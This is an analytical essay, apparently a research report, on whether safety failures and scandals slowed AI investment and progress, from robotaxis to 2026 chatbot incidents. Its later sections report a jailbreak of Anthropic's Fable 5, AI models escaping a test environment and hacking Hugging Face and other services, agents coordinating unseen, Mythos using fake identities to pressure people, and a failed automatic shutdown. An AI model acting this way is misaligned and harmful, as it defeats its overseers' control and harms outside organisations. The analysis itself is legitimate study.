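Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car industry to argue that carelessness is bad for business. Waymo was cautious and open about its safety record, Cruise expanded more aggressively, Uber had a "notoriously lax safety culture", and Tesla's critics accused it of using customers as test subjects. Cruise and Uber failed, while Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations whose cost was still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor write that market success "has been strongly correlated with safety", and they think safety caused some of that success. They say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

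Their explanation of Cruise fits the timing. The general claim is weaker, since it rests on four companies, one of which hadn't yet succeeded or failed. Waymo also began as a Google project in 2009, long before Cruise or Uber's unit existed, and its parent could pay for years of slow testing. Better software makes a car both safer and easier to sell, so good engineering could produce the correlation between safety and success even if customers and regulators cared little about safety. A company can also fail without a scandal, as Argo AI did.

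The two writers also give regulation some credit. Several agencies oversaw the companies, mostly lightly, and the threat of losing a licence restrained the companies' behaviour. A careless company risked losing its own business, which weakened the free-rider problem. The penalty worked because driving on public roads requires permission, but developers generally don't need a permit to train a language model.

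### Waymo after Cruise

In the autumn of 2023, Waymo was open to the public only in Phoenix and San Francisco, and San Francisco riders had to be admitted from a waiting list. By September 2026, it had added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

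Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The lower limits for its ten largest areas add up to about 3,600 cars. In California alone, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That weekly figure is more than 35 times Waymo's weekly rides in all cities before Cruise stopped.

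Waymo expanded despite a series of problems:

- **Gates and chains.** In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars because some had hit barriers such as gates and chains.
- **School buses.** Federal regulators began an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. In December the company recalled about 3,000 cars over the fault.
- **A power cut.** Later that month, traffic lights failed across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. Cars stopped at dark junctions, and a city supervisor called for a hearing, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.
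- **A child.** In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and regulators opened another investigation. Waymo says that it contacted them the same day.

Waymo's recalls were less disruptive than the grounding of the 737 MAX because the company could correct its software across the fleet while the cars stayed in service. The second recall covered more than twice as many cars as the first because the fleet had grown so much in between.

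These incidents may still have slowed Waymo somewhat. It might have opened in more cities without them, and teaching cars to stop for school buses took engineers' time away from other work. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer in California before the September record, and reports that Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there. Those empty miles look more like a problem of matching supply with demand than a result of accidents.

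Cruise's halt in October 2023 delayed service for its customers more than it delayed the best driverless technology, which kept improving because Waymo kept driving. Some cities waited much longer for a service. Cruise had only just begun offering driverless rides in Houston when it halted. Almost three years later, Waymo still had only a little over 50 cars there, if the lower limit of Bloomberg's estimate is a good guide.

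### Do people blame all AI for one system's mistake?

The safety blog Safe Autonomy concluded from Uber and Cruise that one company's bad decision could hurt the whole industry. Experiments give some reason to expect this. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care had been wrongly cut. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

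The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, so a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 60% of the time. Two similar studies, one with a nationally representative sample and one with technology workers, found differences of 0.35 and 0.34.

These three studies had no control group that read about no mistake, so participants might already have expected algorithms to be worse. A fourth study partly addressed this by telling everyone how often such calculations go wrong, and the difference grew to 0.55 standard deviations. Participants also thought algorithms resembled one another more than people do, which accounted for much of the effect. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the extra blame disappeared.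 Knowing more about AI had no detectable effect.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested deliberate wrongdoing rather than error. Participants read about an assistant that either did its job normally or installed malicious software at work to create an excuse for falling behind. The first study, with 720 people, described a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The second, with 684, named the AI or human assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

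| Group that participants rated | After normal behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, blame spread to both AIs and humans, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, it spread to AIs in general but not to humans in general. The extra effect for AIs was modest, explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought worse of humans in general than of AIs in general. They also blamed the AI responsible, which they rated 5.17, much more than other AIs.

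Both sets of experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a short story, so they can't show how long the blame lasts or whether anyone stops using a product because of it.

### What regulators and passengers did

People became more afraid of self-driving cars after the accidents of 2018. *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) describes a AAA survey in which the share of American millennials who said they would be too afraid to ride in one rose from 49% in late 2017 to 64% the next spring. But if even a third of a large city is willing to ride, a company with a few thousand cars will have more customers than it can serve. It can therefore grow rapidly despite widespread fear, at least until it tries to reach everybody.

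Regulators were also more selective than the participants in the experiments. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue on the same streets. The state issues permits to each company separately, so officials who were angry with Cruise could easily punish it alone. A Cruise car had also dragged someone, and Cruise had left the worst part of the accident out of a briefing, while Waymo had done neither. Boston did restrict companies that weren't at fault, but only until it had checked them.

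General suspicion of AI may matter more in court, where a few people decide what a company owes. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes an experiment in which participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver in five of six otherwise identical accidents. The law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski presents data suggesting a similar tendency among 967 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same accident and treated the same injuries as more serious. If judges rule this way in real cases, every operator will pay more for each accident, even if its cars have fewer accidents than human drivers do.

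## AI scandals from 2016 to June 2026 and their effect on investment and progress

Unlike Cruise, developers whose chatbots caused scandals before the summer of 2026 usually decided for themselves what to switch off. They nearly always switched off something small and kept working on new models.

| Failure | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay posts racist abuse, March 2016 | The chatbot | Permanently, after about 16 hours online | Microsoft launched another chatbot, Zo, that December |
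| Google's Bard makes a factual error in an advert, February 2023 | Nothing | No stop | Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later |
| Italy objects to ChatGPT's handling of personal data, March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks | ChatGPT stayed open in nearly all its other markets |
| Google's Gemini draws historically false pictures, February 2024 | Pictures of people | About six months | Google opened its next model to most developers in April |
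| ChatGPT flatters its users, April 2025 | One update to the GPT-4o model | Permanently, after four days in use | OpenAI released GPT-5 in August |
| xAI's Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Grok's written replies on X | Days at most | xAI launched Grok 4 the next day |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people, January 2026 | Some image editing, and Grok itself in a few countries | Weeks in those countries | SpaceX bought xAI in February |
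| Amazon gets past safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers | 14 days for some American organisations, 19 for the public | Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, as access returned |

None of these failures is known to have interrupted the training of a frontier model. They did little physical harm compared with a plane crash, so we can't infer from them how people would react to an AI disaster.

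### Why most of the stops were small

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users quickly taught to repeat racist and sexist abuse. Withdrawing it barely slowed frontier research, because the most advanced work was happening elsewhere. That same month, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Three years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

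The memory of Tay may have delayed other chatbots. Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but didn't open it to the general public, and its executives worried about the company's reputation. In November 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days of criticism. Two weeks later, OpenAI, a much smaller company with less reputation to lose, released ChatGPT, and Google and Meta then hurried to release models of their own. Fear of scandal may have held back releases for a year or more while research continued. It's unclear how much of Google's caution was due to Tay, since a good chatbot also threatened its search business.

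In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for six months, the longest temporary stop in the table. Gemini had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people. Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse to avoid a different kind of scandal, but hadn't allowed for requests where diversity made no sense. Gemini continued to answer questions and write code during the stop.

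OpenAI could respond to ChatGPT's flattery even faster because it still had the previous version of the model. A developer can restore an older version within days, whereas Boeing couldn't replace the 737 MAX with an older aircraft. Before OpenAI released the flattering version, some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests and users' ratings looked good. The flattery may still cost OpenAI money in court, where families have blamed ChatGPT for relatives' suicides.

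In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted praise for Hitler, and xAI deleted the posts and briefly stopped Grok's written replies. Six days later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The contract had presumably been negotiated earlier, but the scandal didn't make the department withdraw.

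### xAI's $20 billion

xAI's next scandal coincided with one of the largest fundraising rounds in the industry. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A researcher found that it was producing thousands of sexually suggestive images an hour, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Just Raised $20 Billion*. On 6 January xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, well above its target of $15 billion. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, contrasted the investors' enthusiasm with the company's failure to control the problem.

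The timing weakens this evidence. News outlets had reported in November that xAI was seeking $15 billion at a valuation of $230 billion, and Sacra, a research company, gives the same valuation for the completed round, so investors had probably agreed on the price before the scandal. xAI's main restrictions on image editing and the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came after the round was announced. The scandal didn't make the deal collapse in the first week or so, but the round doesn't show what investors would have paid if they had known about the scandal from the start.

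The money was going into frontier development. Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026) lists the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors and reports that xAI was already training its next model, Grok 5. An image scandal gives a company no technical reason to stop a training run, and investors who expect the next model to be valuable have little reason to ask the company to stop.

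Later deals are only slightly better evidence of how the scandal over Grok's images affected investment. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, about 9% more than in January. But Musk controlled both companies, so independent buyers hadn't set the price. SpaceX went public in June, in what was then the largest initial public offering ever. Those investors knew about the images and bought anyway, although many were presumably more interested in rockets and satellites.

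### What Italy's ban did to programmers

Italy's ban on ChatGPT came suddenly, and people in neighbouring countries kept their access. This created a natural experiment, in which an event affects one group but not a similar one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used it to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban and the week after.

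The estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of programmers in every country did some work on a typical day before the ban. After the ban, the share falls to 17% in Italy and, because Easter is approaching, to 18% in neighbouring countries. Italy's share would probably have fallen by 2 points without the ban, so the ban's effect is the remaining drop of 1 percentage point.

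Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, although they resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. The effect shrank over the following days. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't clearly change, but they did slightly less routine work.

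The likely reason losing ChatGPT helped beginners is that it often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners took longer to notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky also suggest that ChatGPT may have distracted them.

The claim that the ban halved programmers' output comes from an earlier version of this research. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied just over 8,000 programmers and used finished software releases as its preferred measure of output. A programmer with a listed employer or other organisation normally had a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day. This fell by 1.2 percentage points for the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. The other three measures didn't change significantly for these programmers, and none of the four did for programmers without a listed organisation. With eight independent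 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The tests here weren't fully independent, but the later paper deserves more weight because it uses far more programmers and broader measures.

Both versions found that people looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy. Use of Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, also jumped. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one early chatbot for a few working days when substitutes were available. Losing the models of 2026, which do much more of a programmer's work, would probably matter more.

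The ban affected users rather than OpenAI's researchers, so it wouldn't have slowed frontier research much even if it had halved Italian programmers' output. A ban that stopped a developer's own staff from using its best model, as the American government's order did in June 2026, could slow that research more directly.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company said it would widen access if it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the June release, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards, partly by moving staff from other teams. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted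 partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Safety work thus helped Anthropic release a model that it would otherwise have kept from the public.

Fable stayed online for less than four days. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

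At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company objected that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

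Officials had other reasons besides the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. The Commerce Secretary's letter also mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable launched. Anthropic had also spent months fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. It is unclear how much the jailbreak mattered. When a member of Congress asked about a report on Jassy's role, a Commerce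 official declined to confirm or deny it, according to S&P Global.

### Did stronger safeguards end the stop?

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier to filter requests, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

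Safety work appears to have shortened this stop. A company without experienced safety staff might have needed much longer to build the classifier. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had quickly fixed the problem or paused access.

But this explanation doesn't fit the order in which the models returned very well. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, yet it came back first. The government seems to have accepted it because only approved American organisations could use it. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. These promises, or pressure from companies that wanted the models back, may have mattered as much as Fable's classifier.

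The new classifier may not have prevented much harm either. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software need to ask. The new classifier also disrupts customers' everyday work by blocking a larger number of harmless coding requests.

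Judged only by when the public could use the model, another week of work on Fable's safeguards before launch would have saved time on average if it cut the chance of the 19-day stop by more than about 37 percentage points. A reduction that large seems unlikely, since outside experts and government testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for anyone, and that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

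If the anonymous source is right, taking Fable offline for a day or two after the discovery, while engineers fixed the problem, would have avoided most of the 19 days. Cruise's case also suggested that how a company deals with officials after a failure can matter more than the failure itself. But Anthropic says the government gave it no details of the threat when setting the deadline, which would have made a quick fix hard.

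### Effects beyond two models

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models just before release doesn't slow frontier development. This is mostly right. Anthropic kept its other models available throughout and launched Sonnet 5 the week Fable returned.

The order may still have slowed research, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reports that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed its models for their jobs. If AI speeds up AI research, researchers who lost the best model for two weeks would have worked more slowly. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how large this effect was, but it is the clearest way any of these eight cases could have affected the pace of progress. The more developers rely on their newest models, the more an order like this could delay the next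 model.

The government also limited a release by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI says the government requested this limit, and Quartz (2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. By 9 July, the government had approved a wider launch.

OpenAI's limit may not be spillover from Anthropic's case, although it looks like it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI linked the limit to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Fable's release. The order directed agencies to create a system for vetting new models. Officials also worried about the models' abilities in hacking and biology. OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people before the full launch, so part of the wait might have happened anyway.

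The ban may affect customers' choices for longer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that businesses, especially in Europe, learned from even a temporary ban not to depend on American frontier models for anything essential. Many more American companies also started discussing open models, which they can run on their own computers and no foreign government can switch off. The best open models were Chinese, so a ban meant partly to keep American technology from China could have sent customers to Chinese developers. AI adoption as a whole would then continue, but with different suppliers.

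Investors seem to have been less troubled. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. The listing still went ahead in November and, CBS News reported, raised a record sum.

### Did investment and capability slow down?

If scandals slowed AI much, the yearly figures might dip. The table uses capital spending by Alphabet, which owns Google and was involved in two of the scandals. The last column uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

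| Year | Scandals | Alphabet's capital spending | Task length for the best model METR tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Galactica | $31 billion | Under 1 minute |
| 2023 | Bard's error, Italy's ban | $32 billion | Under 10 minutes |
| 2024 | Gemini's pictures | $53 billion | About 40 minutes |
| 2025 | ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's posts | $91 billion | About 5 hours |

Alphabet's spending hardly grew in the year of Bard's error, then rose by almost two-thirds in the year of Gemini's pictures. Spending kept rising elsewhere in the industry in 2026, when Meta was on course to spend an estimated $145 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Kahn. AI capabilities also kept improving. In tests that Anthropic ran before Fable's release, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

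A rising trend doesn't prove that the scandals had no effect, because investment might have risen even faster without them. If Alphabet would have spent $58 billion in 2024 without the scandal over Gemini's pictures, instead of $53 billion, then the scandal reduced AI investment by $5 billion, but the table would still show rapid growth. A falling trend can also be misleading, because investment can fall for other reasons. According to Stanford University's AI Index, worldwide corporate investment in AI fell from about $361 billion in 2021 to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. Most of that decline came before the Bard and Italy scandals, as interest rates rose and companies made fewer acquisitions.

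Scandals and growth also share causes. Regulators, journalists and investors all pay more attention to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Companies that grow fast will therefore tend to have more scandals, even if each scandal slows them down.

The capability measure is too rough to reveal a short delay. METR found that the task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-month delay would leave the best model at about 4.5 hours instead of 5. METR's margin of error for that model ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, so a delay of several months could easily go unnoticed. The figures still make it unlikely that any of the scandals stopped frontier progress for a year.

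### Share prices

Event studies could help, but far fewer exist for AI scandals than for air crashes. One reason is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, unlike Google's parent company, had no publicly traded shares when their scandals happened.

On 8 February 2023, as news of Bard's error spread, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% while the American market fell about 1.1%. If Alphabet's shares usually move 1.1% when the market moves 1%, they fell about 6.5 percentage points more than the market's decline would predict, a loss of more than $80 billion in market value. On the Monday after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, the shares fell about 4% more than the market.

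An $80 billion loss is very large for a mistake about a telescope in an advert, and investors may have been less worried that Google was careless than that it was losing to Microsoft. Microsoft had announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February, and Google's own presentation the next day disappointed many people. If investors were punishing Google for being slow, the sensible response was to release Bard sooner.

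## The AI security incidents and training pauses of July to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, safety failures began to interrupt the training of frontier models as well as the use of finished ones. OpenAI halted some of its research in July, after its models left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and it paused training in August and again in September. These pauses are the most direct evidence so far that a safety failure can slow work on the best models. But they all happened at OpenAI, which itself decided when to stop and is the main source of information about what it stopped.

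### The incidents

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their abilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI's staff later said that AI agents had been working together for months before the hack without employees noticing.

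Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta reported the hack that began with a testing company's mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 instances in which GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Mythos attempted attacks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In one case, Mythos created fake online identities to pressure people, the Office of Rep. Lieu reports. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test onto the open internet. In the other cases, somebody had given the model internet access, on purpose or by accident.

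OpenAI then searched its records for more incidents. By late October it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Some of this activity happened before the Hugging Face hack. In June an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September. The number of known incidents therefore grew partly because OpenAI looked harder, so the increase doesn't show that its models were behaving worse each month.

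### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has described six separate stops. Only some of them affected training, and one had nothing to do with an accident.

| Start | What stopped | When it resumed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or early summer | Staff use of a model built for very long tasks | Partly, some weeks before 20 July | Unwanted behaviour during use |
| July | Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | Gradually, one project at a time | The Hugging Face hack |
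| 7 August | Work on the Astra model that fell below a new security standard | Much of it was still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible skill at hacking |
| Disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | The hack and Astra |
| Disclosed 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No start date announced | The hack and Astra |
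| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 1 October | A research model's unauthorised internet access |

The earliest of these pauses went best. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited number of staff used it, it sometimes did things they hadn't allowed, which OpenAI's earlier tests had failed to predict. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access for staff and saw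 no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

In August OpenAI wrote that this monitoring had concentrated on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, the areas it considered most dangerous, and hadn't covered every case in which a model used tools. The Hugging Face hack began in a test of the models' abilities, so the monitoring may not have covered it. After the hack, OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then checked each research project before letting it resume.

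The stop on 7 August had a different cause. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

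The cause of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI named both the hack and Astra, but it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reports. The hack may mainly have led the company to do in weeks what it had planned to do over a longer period.

The September pause is the clearest case of an accident stopping training, although it began five days after the 20 September accident. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two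 and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had set a target of 30 minutes to raise an alarm and another 30 to pause anything that staff couldn't clear. It met the first target but missed the second. By November it had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company doesn't appear to have announced whether its largest planned run has begun. If that run started only on 1 October, it was delayed by at least six weeks, longer than either of the dated pauses.

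### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a figure for either. The two training pauses with known dates total about 20 days. The actual delay to the company could be shorter, since smaller training runs continued in August and may have taught researchers something useful. But some projects were still waiting for a secure environment, and the delay could be longer if those turn out to matter.

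Investigating the hack was cheap by comparison. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so even $15 million is about five hours' revenue.

Permanent monitoring could eventually delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a task needs, though this varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, 100 units of computing power would support only about 83 units of monitored work. The loss to research as a whole would be smaller, since this overhead doesn't apply to pretraining or to work without tools. If monitoring slowed OpenAI's research by 5%, the company would lose about 18 days a year, and after little more than a year it would have lost more time to monitoring than to the two pauses.

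Preparing for each training run may also take longer. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems appear, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

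The accidents caused only part of this expense and delay. OpenAI would have needed better isolation and monitoring for stronger models anyway, and would have paid for most of it whether it acted before or after the hack. The avoidable part was the time researchers spent waiting while engineers rebuilt systems already in use. Utilities had a similar problem when new rules forced them to alter half-built nuclear reactors. If OpenAI had built the safeguards earlier, engineers could have done much of the work while training continued.

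Suppose the accidents delayed OpenAI by the full 20 days, and earlier precautions would have made them 50 percentage points less likely. Those precautions would then have saved time on average if they delayed training by less than about 10 days, or about six and a half days if half of the August pause was due to Astra. That is a plausible amount of time for one company to spend on extra safety work, but far too little to justify holding back models for months if speed is the only reason.

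The pauses also interrupted safety research, which uses the same computers and often the same models. OpenAI moved its safety projects to the new environments before its other work, which probably shortened the delay. A company that restarted its commercial projects first would have waited longer for the knowledge it needed to train safely.

### Did frontier AI slow down?

OpenAI's releases hardly slowed. It had government approval to launch GPT-5.6 widely by 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Launches were therefore about two months apart both before and after the September pause, although customers would have had GPT-6.1 in between if OpenAI hadn't held it back. Astra reached the public within five weeks of the announcement that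 it might be critically dangerous.

Other developers kept releasing models too. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June and Sonnet 5 around the start of July, and had released Fable 5.2 by mid-November. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

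Model releases are a poor measure of a training pause's effect, because a developer finishes most of the work on a model well before launch. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Sam Altman said that the company still expected to release a new model soon but that the pause would affect later ones. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his remark in 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. If Altman was right, the models released in September and November are weak evidence about the delay, and a model due in 2027 may be the first to arrive late.

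Researchers have another measure of progress, which doesn't depend on launch dates. In November OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. It used a form called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*.

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text in the test, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower value is better. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

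METR fitted two straight lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, a model that gave the right answer a typical probability of 50% would improve to about 51% after a year at the old rate, or 58% at the new one.

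OpenAI's models improved much faster in the year of its pauses than in any earlier year, but the speedup came about five months before the Hugging Face hack. These figures also measure pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning, which is what the August pause stopped. The September pause was broader, but OpenAI's restart announcement mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal use, so pretraining may have continued through that pause too. The figures show that the pauses didn't prevent rapid progress in pretraining, but they can't show how much progress in reinforcement learning OpenAI lost.

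The jump may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of saved-up research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, the pauses could have slowed new research without any visible effect, because the company was still releasing the results of older work.

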